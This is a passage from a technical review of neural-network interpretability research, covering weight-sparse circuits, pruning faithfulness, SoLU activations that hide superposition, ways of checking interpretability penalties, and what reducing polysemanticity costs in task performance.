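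The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. The other 32 might serve other behaviours, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the nodes had the same meaning across all the training data, and found that only some did. The best example of one that did is the node that carries the copied quote type, which was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. This node would count as polysemantic under a score that treats positive and negative responses as separate features, although it represents a single variable.

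A second circuit, which counts nested brackets, shows that such an explanation can predict mistakes. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day of work on each circuit. The bracket circuit uses only six channels, but these have 283 connections to the rest of the network, too many to trace easily without knowing the task in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

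### When a pruned circuit differs from the model

Drori found that pruning can produce circuits that look convincing but do not match what the full model does. In one test, he changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the real task had about ten nodes.

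Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The examples used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it could not have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used only that rule.

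Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Whether a neuron has a single meaning can therefore depend on which of the two one looks at.

The mismatches may be partly due to a step that rescales activations before the output. Pruning leaves few active nodes, so the activations are small. The rescaling then magnifies them, which turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori kept the scale from the full model, the circuits became much larger, but some mismatches remained.

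Drori set deleted nodes to zero, rather than to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, because this gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, so his results may exaggerate the problem in the original work. One commenter suggested a stricter test, in which a faithful circuit should still work even when an adversary deletes whichever set of discarded nodes raises the loss most.

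Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. But the evidence that sparse models are more interpretable comes largely from the sizes of pruned circuits, so he recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has one map that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that converts them back.

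Training adds three terms to the usual loss. The first measures how accurately the bridges convert the activations. For the second, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The third swaps the two models' roles. The second and third terms compare the final predictions with those of the dense model alone, which encourages the sparse model to compute the same things at the same layers.

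To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues used a four-layer sparse model in which one residual channel represents the type of quote. They changed that channel from its value for a double quote to its value for a single quote, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers regard these results as preliminary. Bridges leave the dense model unchanged, so its neurons are as polysemantic as before.

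### Small circuits and single meanings

A small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to both quotation marks and loops. Pruning for the quote task uses only examples with quotation marks, so the neuron seems to have a single meaning in the resulting circuit. The same neuron could also appear in a separate small circuit for loops.

Ordinary models can have small circuits too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that circuits built from a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

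*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts small circuits from a trained model by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices. The units of the circuit are the steps between these two matrices. In GPT-2 Small, this gave a loss of 3.44 after some fine-tuning, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. It used less than 1 per cent as many tokens, not counting those that originally trained GPT-2. Only about 68 per cent of the comparison model's weights were zero, so it was much less sparse than the sparsest OpenAI models. Because the product approximates the original weights, the neurons should respond to much the same things as before, so the circuits can become smaller without the neurons becoming more monosemantic.

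Earlier work on image networks also found that removing weights did not make individual neurons more interpretable. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights of ResNet-50 and retrained it from an early point in training. They counted a neuron as interpretable if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with a concept. The required overlap was only 5 per cent of the combined area, so a neuron with several meanings could easily pass. The number of interpretable neurons stayed about the same until less than 17 per cent of the weights were left, and then fell. Räuker and colleagues cite a similar negative result for sparse attention.

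The OpenAI models are sparser and can be much wider, so these results may not apply to them. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as "somewhat interpretable". In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the network. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of units.

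*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives more direct evidence about neurons, from a model that limits how many neurons are active instead of how many connections there are. The model has five layers and was trained on children's stories, and only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from their top-activating examples, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other examples. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, 67 per cent for a dense model of the same width, and 50 per cent for guessing. The model's circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons under an even stricter limit on activity, but children's stories probably contain fewer features than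 ordinary text, so this model may have had enough neurons for most of them.

### Explaining single weights

Sparse models have few enough nonzero weights that researchers can try to explain them one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and record where the sparse model's predictions change most. From these places, a language model writes up to 100 short programs as candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, for example "the current token is a number".

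Each program's score comes from two tests. The first removes the weight everywhere except where the program says it matters, and the second removes it only there. Suppose a program says a weight matters only at numbers, and removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it only at numbers undoes 90 per cent of this increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 10 per cent, the program scores 0.9. The score is the smaller of the first proportion and one minus the second. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all positions. The limit on positions rules out programs that are nearly always true.

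The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The final column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Reliably (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

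The sparse models do better on every measure, and the relative gap is widest on the strictest one. The models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the programs, although the percentages varied by up to 30 percentage points. Even so, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model did not pass reliably. Some of these may have a clear role that the programs could not express, because the programs mostly used one to three neighbouring tokens. The test is also limited to when a weight matters and does not cover what the weight does.

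One neuron in the OpenAI model responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained a separate description for each. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Like the dog-head neuron, this neuron could count as having one meaning or several, but it has so few nonzero input weights that researchers can at least see what it combines.

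## Checking whether the trained network is easier to understand

Training on a polysemanticity score usually improves the score, but people may find the network no easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most instructive test of this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), where they tried to make the neurons of language models clearer by changing the activation function instead of adding a penalty to the loss. They had people rate hundreds of neurons, but then found signs that the models had kept mixed features where the raters could not see them.

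### Neurons that compete

Language models often use the activation function GELU, which acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Here x is the list of totals that the neurons of a layer have computed. The softmax function turns this list into positive fractions that add up to 1. Neuron i gets the fraction exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), so the neurons with the largest totals get nearly everything. Each total is then multiplied by its own fraction. The paper gives three examples with four neurons:

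| Totals | Activations (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

In the first example, the large totals suppress the small ones. The other two show why SoLU should discourage polysemantic neurons. A feature with its own neuron keeps its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons becomes much weaker. This happens even when the two vectors of totals have the same length. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU shrinks it to a quarter of that length.

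### What the raters found

The raters were some of the paper's authors. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets in which it activated strongly, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.

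In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. With 240 neurons of each kind, chance is very unlikely to explain this rise. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, or about five more neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated for people to recognise in two minutes, or that SoLU may have less effect in deep models.

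A known weakness of the ratings was that the snippets all contained strong activations, so the raters rarely saw text that fitted their rule but didn't activate the neuron. They could therefore label a neuron a music neuron even if it responded to only some phrases about music.

### How the mixed features survived

With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides the results by their standard deviation. With this addition, the SoLU models performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

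The researchers had hoped that LayerNorm would fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. But they came to believe that at least part of the improvement happened because LayerNorm lets superposition back in.

For example, suppose there are four neurons. One feature is the only one represented by neuron 1, and it produces the totals (4, 0, 0, 0). Another is spread over neurons 3 and 4 and produces (0, 0, 1, 1).

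| Features present | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the feature with its own neuron | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Only the spread feature | 0, 0, 0.37, 0.37 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Both | 3.6, 0, 0.04, 0.04 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |

After SoLU, the strongest activation for the first feature is ten times that for the spread feature. After LayerNorm, it is less than twice that for the spread feature, so the next layer can read the spread feature easily. When both features are present, the spread one almost disappears, because LayerNorm rescales all the activations together. Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models have two such tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and mixed features have a large effect only when the dominant ones are absent.

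The raters looked at the activations before LayerNorm, where the mixed features are faint. The algebra makes this more serious. LayerNorm gives the same result if every activation is divided by the same number, so the softmax's denominator cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

A model with the activation function x · exp(x) would therefore produce exactly the same outputs, although its neurons would not visibly suppress one another. The suppression changes the numbers that people inspect but not the model's behaviour.

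This may also explain a disagreement between the raters. All three passed about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons, but two passed about 40 per cent of the ordinary neurons and the third passed only 20 per cent. The third rater was less willing to ignore weak activations, which SoLU shrinks before the raters see them. The extra LayerNorm also had an effect of its own, since a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models.

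To look for the hidden features, Elhage and colleagues examined texts from the whole range of activation levels, before and after LayerNorm. One neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning responded to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blind, so the result could be biased, but the effect was large enough for the researchers to believe it.

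They still regarded SoLU as an improvement because it let them understand many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress before. But they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly think that those activations showed all the features.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating method itself. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly when researchers try to make the strong activations monosemantic. They now think the method is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. The interpretability illusion described earlier arose by accident from the data, but here the design of the network favoured it.

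### Other ways to score well and stay opaque

A penalty can produce the same result as SoLU without any LayerNorm, because later layers can use weak activations directly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined seven polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 and found that most of them had different typical activations for different concepts, with limited overlap. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for recipes and 2 for contracts. Two neurons in the next layer can then compute

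ReLU(a) − 1.25 ReLU(a − 2),

which is 2 for contracts and 0 for recipes. A penalty that considers only strong activations would treat this neuron as monosemantic, although the network uses both of its meanings.

Mixed features can also move to layers that the penalty does not cover. If a penalty stops the neurons in layer 5 from representing a feature, the feature can stay in the residual stream and share neurons with other features in layer 6. Even a penalty on every MLP layer does not prevent mixing in the attention layers or the residual stream.

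The average number of meanings per neuron can also fall without any neuron becoming clearer. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons with one meaning and 50 with four, so the average is 2.5. If 40 of the polysemantic neurons die and the score leaves out dead neurons, the average falls to 1.5. If the network instead gains a duplicate of each monosemantic neuron, the average falls to 2.

Finally, a network can divide one meaning among many neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw something like this as their models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Each of these neurons has a narrow, consistent meaning and would score well. But to understand how the model handles hexadecimal numbers, someone would have to find all of these neurons and notice that they belong together.

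Scores for single neurons can miss changes in groups of neurons. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed units of an image transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. The units' average selectivity barely changed, going from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale where 1 means that a unit responds to a single class.

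Ranka and colleagues then took the 16 units most active for a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into the network as it processed another image. In the ordinary network, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. In the network trained with the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79. They conclude that there is a real gain in interpretability that scores for single neurons don't measure.

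The experiment shows that the network had changed in a way the score could not detect, but it is less clear that the change makes the network easier for people to understand. The penalty makes neighbouring units similar, so the 16 units may have a larger effect partly because more of them carry the same signal. The 16 units were also only 6 per cent closer together on the grid than in the ordinary network. The selectivity score is based on classes, so it is a poor measure of monosemanticity, as explained earlier.

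### When training targets an interpretability measure

Some recent work suggests that optimising a measure can have benefits beyond improving that measure. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders to increase a score almost identical to M, the activation-weighted similarity score described earlier. The penalty is one minus the average score of the active units in a batch. With the fast formula, it added only about 4 per cent to the training time.

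In one autoencoder, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.42, while the share of variation the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.68 to 0.65. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured class purity, which was not part of the loss. Class purity is the proportion of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. It rose for every combination of image network and autoencoder they tried, in the best case from 0.15 to 0.72.

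They also examined weaker activations. Without the penalty, one unit responded most strongly to polar bears but more weakly to sports and food. With the penalty, it responded mostly to bears at every activation level. This is the right kind of check, and the score favors such a result because it includes weak activations. But this is only one unit, and it ranked among the best 600 in both autoencoders. Class purity is also related to the score, since images of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, and a unit's purity can rise because it responds to fewer images.

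Measures that rely on written descriptions can also be at fault. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) studied expert-written descriptions of autoencoder features and found a collision rate of 82.1 per cent, where a collision means the same description applies to more than one feature. The usual scores test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, and they do not fall when the description fits other features equally well. The paper presents this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target. If training rewarded neurons that are easy to describe, broad labels such as "nouns" could earn high scores without distinguishing one neuron from another.

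Small circuits carry a similar risk, as the mismatches between pruned circuits and full models showed. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori advises against judging methods only by circuit size and task loss. One of his circuits left out the attention pattern that the full model used to find a name. The circuit could attend equally to every word because it relied on signals that were strong only at names.

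### A checking procedure

A fair check compares the trained network with one that has the same architecture, data and amount of training, and differs only in the penalty. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows why the amount of training must match. Further training without pruning made the neurons of an image transformer worse at separating classes, lowering their average score from 0.85 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A copy that was pruned and given the same further training scored 0.79, so anyone comparing it only with the original network would have wrongly attributed the decline to pruning.

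The two networks should also perform about equally well. Ranka and colleagues found that an autoencoder needed 11 per cent fewer active features to represent their penalised network, which could mean that it had less superposition. But the penalised network was also 1.6 percentage points less accurate, and accuracy statistically explained 72 per cent of the variation in the number of active features across their nine networks. The penalised network may therefore have needed fewer features because it had learned less.

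The second score, which training did not use, should differ from the penalty in its assumptions as well as its formula. If the penalty uses embeddings, the check could use class labels or human descriptions. Leavitt and Morcos confirmed the effect of their penalty with a second measure of class selectivity, but this cannot show whether class selectivity is the right property to measure. Measures can also disagree about the same network. When hisku kept only the most active 10 per cent of neurons active, a sparse autoencoder needed fewer features to describe the activations but reconstructed them less accurately.

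The score also needs a baseline from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with randomised weights. In many cases, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially in larger models. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. A penalised network could improve its score in the same way, by replacing abstract neurons with neurons that detect particular tokens. Measuring how widely each neuron's activation is spread over different tokens, as Heap and colleagues did for features, would reveal such a change.

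Raters should see examples from several bands of activation, from just above zero to the maximum, and inputs that fit the neuron's description but don't activate it. The activations should be those that the next layer receives, after any normalisation. This would have exposed the mixed features in the SoLU models. Raters also need enough examples from each band. If a second meaning accounts for 5 per cent of the activations in a band, a random sample of 20 will miss it 36 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 will miss it about 5 per cent of the time.

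The check should cover every layer, including the attention layers and any layers without a penalty, as well as the residual stream. It should also report how many neurons are dead and how many respond almost identically to another neuron. Canonical correlation analysis is useful here because it compares the activations of two networks while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. Leavitt and Morcos used it to test whether their networks had merely hidden class selectivity in combinations of neurons. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the axes. For a penalty meant to make neurons clearer, a mere rotation would be a good result, because it would mean that the old features now line up with neurons. A large difference would suggest that the network represents different features,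 or fewer.

**Interventions.** If a neuron seems to represent Korean text, switching it off should harm predictions on Korean and little else. Switching off randomly chosen neurons is a necessary control, because a penalised network may be more fragile in general. Zhang found this kind of fragility in pruned networks when testing attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for a decision. The test removes the marked pixels first and measures how quickly the network loses confidence. Pruned networks lost confidence faster, which normally indicates a better map, but this also happened when pixels were removed in random order. At 90 per cent sparsity, the maps were hardly better than a random order.

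Repairing a network is stronger evidence than damaging it, because far more changes cause damage than undo it. Zhang removed 70 per cent of a network's weights, then restored those in the circuit for a particular class. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92 to 48 per cent after the removal and returned to 92 after the restoration. Over 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage, measured by the probability given to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random parts of the network undid at most 42 per cent. A single neuron could be tested in a similar way, by restoring its activation after a wider intervention.

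**People predicting behaviour.** The last test is whether people can predict from a neuron's description which new texts will activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the automatic version described earlier, in which a language model predicts what will activate a unit. The new texts should include some that activate similar neurons, so that a vague description leads to wrong predictions.

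People can predict activations without understanding how the network uses them, so the test should also ask them to predict the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. A control group should make the same predictions after seeing only examples of inputs and outputs. Without this group, it would be unclear whether people succeeded because the neurons are clear or because the task is easy.

A wrong explanation of a network can still predict its outputs correctly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this for a tool that replaces parts of a network with more interpretable components. In a toy model whose workings were known, the tool could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of single-step calculations that gave the same answers. People should therefore also predict the effect of changing a neuron in the middle of the calculation.

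The raters should not know which network has the penalty, and preferably should not have designed the penalty. Rating 60 neurons per model is usually enough to detect a rise from 35 to 60 per cent, but detecting a rise from 33 to 42 per cent with 80 per cent reliability would take about 450 per model. At one to two minutes per neuron, that is 15 to 30 hours of work.

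## What the penalty costs in task performance

A penalty that slightly reduces polysemanticity should barely affect task performance, but one that removes all of it from a network of fixed width could lower performance substantially.

### Why the first reduction is cheap

Elhage and colleagues argue that the slope of the task loss is zero at the amount of superposition where ordinary training settles, so a small reduction in superposition raises the loss very little. A simple formula describes how the loss increases with larger reductions.

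Let L(P) be the lowest task loss that a network can reach with a polysemanticity score of P, and let P₀ be its score after ordinary training. Near P₀,

L(P) ≈ L(P₀) + ½c(P₀ − P)²,

where c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Adding the penalty λP moves the minimum to P₀ − λ/c and raises the task loss by λ²/2c. Doubling λ therefore doubles the reduction and quadruples the cost. With P₀ = 4 and c = 0.02:

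| λ | Score P | Increase in task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.09 |

The first full point of reduction costs 0.01, and the third costs 0.05.

This gives a way to choose λ. Suppose a trial run with λ = 0.01 lowers the score by 0.5. Then c is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the designer will accept a loss increase of 0.02, setting λ²/2c = 0.02 gives a λ of about 0.028 and a predicted score of 2.6. The change in score is better for estimating c than the change in loss, because the trial run's predicted loss increase of 0.0025 could easily be smaller than the difference between runs from two random starting points.

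The quadratic is only reliable near P₀, so the designer still has to measure the real curve. To do this, the designer trains networks with several values of λ, each from several starting points, and plots the task loss against a second score that training did not use. The best λ is the largest one that keeps the task loss within the accepted limit, unless the second score stops improving at a smaller λ.

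### When the argument fails

The argument depends on training having reached a minimum, which is doubtful for a language model whose training stops while the loss is still falling. It also depends on the score changing at a steady rate near P₀, and some scores don't.

In the earlier example, two rare features share one dimension, with weights 1 and −1. A penalty could shrink the second weight to −b. If the features almost never occur together, this increases the loss by (1 − b²)² times the increase from dropping the second feature. The table compares this increase with two of the scores described earlier, computed from the absolute responses 1 and b.

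| b | Strongest response as a share of the total | Effective number of features | Cost, as % of dropping the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.99 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.94 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The first step barely reduces task performance, but it also hardly changes what the unit responds to. Relative to the change in the effective number, performance falls fastest at the start, and going from 2 to 1.94 accounts for a quarter of the total loss in performance. A penalty proportional to this score would therefore leave the two features fully shared until λ was large enough to make dropping one of them worthwhile. To reach a point in between, the designer could instead penalise the squared distance from a target score.

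In real networks, the loss of accuracy also depends on what the penalty targets. An L1 penalty made a language model's activity very sparse with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas rewarding class selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at the smallest strength tested.

### Superposition as extra width

The penalty may greatly reduce overall task performance, because superposition lets a network behave like a wider one. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured how much this helps as networks grow. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features and a hidden layer of m dimensions. Some features were more common than others. In many of the experiments, the i-th most common feature appeared with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so frequencies fall more steeply when α is larger.

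Liu and colleagues controlled superposition by changing the weight decay, which normally shrinks all the weights a little at each step. With ordinary decay, the directions of the rarer features shrank to zero and the network kept only the most common features. With negative decay, which pushes every feature's direction towards length one, the network represented nearly all the features.

In the first case, the loss comes from the features the network drops. If α is above 1, their total frequency falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) as the network gets wider. In the second case, the loss comes from interference. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, so the loss is also roughly proportional to 1/m. This holds for many frequency distributions, but when α is above 1.5 the loss falls faster, as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

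With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by 13 per cent without superposition and by half with strong superposition. At equal width, the networks with more superposition also had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction for strong superposition. The average squared overlap between the directions for different tokens in the models' final layer also fell roughly as 1/m.

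These results concern learned features and the width of the residual stream, so they do not show how much task performance a network would lose if its MLP neurons were made monosemantic. Shi and colleagues also point out that the analysis treats each token as a feature and does not measure the intermediate layers. Other explanations of the scaling could give a similar exponent.

The fitted curve can still be used to express the harm from a penalty as an equivalent reduction in model size. Suppose limited width accounts for 0.5 of a model's loss and a penalty adds 0.05. The penalty then raises that part of the loss by 10 per cent, about as much as making an ordinary model 10 per cent narrower. In the Chinchilla family of language models, where the number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.52, the narrower model would have about 23 per cent fewer parameters. By the same kind of comparison,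 SoLU without its extra LayerNorm hurt performance as much as shrinking the model by 30 to 50 per cent.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network must also compute new features from the ones it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with m yes-or-no features, only a few of which are present at once. The network has to report, for every pair of features, whether both are present.

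The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues instead give each neuron a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it activates whenever at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, the next layer averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both features. Some of these neurons also activate for other pairs, but rarely when few features are present, and averaging keeps the error small.

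The number of pairs grows as m²/2, but the number of neurons grows only as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the input features are in superposition. In a simpler version of the construction, where each input feature has its own neuron, Shi and colleagues put the logarithmic factor at about 25 billion for a million features, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is a poor guide to networks of practical size.

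Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that there is a limit to this saving. For a layer that has to compute m′ pairs, they found that:

- the layer needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons;
- its parameters need at least about m′ log m′ bits;
- a layer with about √m′ × log m′ neurons is enough to give exact answers.

If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors, the layer needs at least 4,500 neurons for a million pairs, and 20,000 are enough. With one neuron per pair, it would need a million. If a penalty made every neuron in the 20,000-neuron layer monosemantic, the layer could compute at most 2 per cent of the pairs.

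Sharing neurons reduces the number of parameters much less than the number of neurons. A monosemantic neuron for one pair needs only two connections. Specifying two inputs out of a million takes about 40 bits, so a million such neurons need 40 million bits, while any network that does the same work needs at least roughly 20 million bits. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. A very wide layer with few connections could therefore do the same work without sharing neurons.

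Kong and colleagues found evidence for this when they spread a fixed number of non-zero weights over more neurons. Accuracy rose on their logical tasks, most where many features had to share neurons, and also in convolutional image networks and deeper networks. Shi and colleagues add that splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well as splitting them by clause, so a designer would not need to know the features in advance. However, current chips handle scattered weights slowly, which is also why weight-sparse transformers take so much compute.

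The bounds apply to a layer that can compute any selection of pairs given the right weights. They don't show that training finds such weights, and a series of experiments described by Shi and colleagues suggests that it often may not. The task was to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. In the first experiment, the network did better than a solution that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. This result looked like computation in superposition. A later study traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the target, and removing the mixing eliminated it.

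A third study trained a network on a clean version of the task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others, so a penalty on polysemantic neurons would have reduced its performance little or not at all. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, the network used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, however, shared neurons between features even with squared error. How much a penalty reduces performance therefore depends on the task and the loss as well as the number of neurons.

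### Sharing as an efficient code

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, estimate the value of letting features share dimensions by treating a layer as an information channel. Suppose a feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs and its value takes 16 bits to write down. Encoding whether the feature is present takes 0.08 bits on average. Encoding its value adds an average of 0.16 bits, because the 16 bits are needed for only 1 per cent of inputs. The total is 0.24 bits, or 1.5 per cent of the 16 bits that a dedicated dimension could carry, so an ideal code could fit about 66 such features into each dimension.

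The general formula for the share of a dimension that a feature needs is

R = 1 − S + [−S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S)]/H,

where S is the probability that the feature is absent and H is the number of bits in its value. Marshall and Kirchner found that this fits the toy-model results of Elhage and colleagues well, except where the networks settled into stable arrangements such as opposite pairs.

Sharing neurons between features can also protect information from noise. If dropout erases 10 per cent of the neurons in each of ten layers, a code without redundancy keeps 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of its capacity. An error-correcting code can restore the message after every layer, so the network keeps 90 per cent. Such a code spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features. A penalty that prevents this could make a network more fragile, even if it has enough neurons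 for all its features.

These are limits on how much information a layer can carry, and a network may not need to carry that much. Marshall and Kirchner found that networks trained with more dropout had more redundant activations. But redundancy does not require polysemantic neurons, since a network can make several copies of a monosemantic one. In the image network that Dreyer and colleagues studied, dropout made the neurons more redundant and clearer.

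### If computation is the scarce resource

All these estimates of the performance loss assume a fixed number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues reply that the real limit on a network is the amount of computation. In an ordinary layer, computation grows with the number of neurons because the computer evaluates every neuron on every input.

Suppose only active neurons used compute. If ten rare features, each present in 1 per cent of inputs, shared a neuron, it would be active on just under 10 per cent of inputs. Ten dedicated neurons would each be active on 1 per cent, so together they would use about the same compute as the shared neuron, without interference between the features.

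Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this than ordinary ones. They divide the neurons of an MLP layer into blocks called experts, and a small router chooses a few experts for each token. The model doesn't run the other experts, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. For example, it can skip a neuron for German text when it processes French. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition.

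*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. An ordinary network used all 20 dimensions on every input. The mixture-of-experts networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used 4 or 5 dimensions at a time. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts represented fewer.

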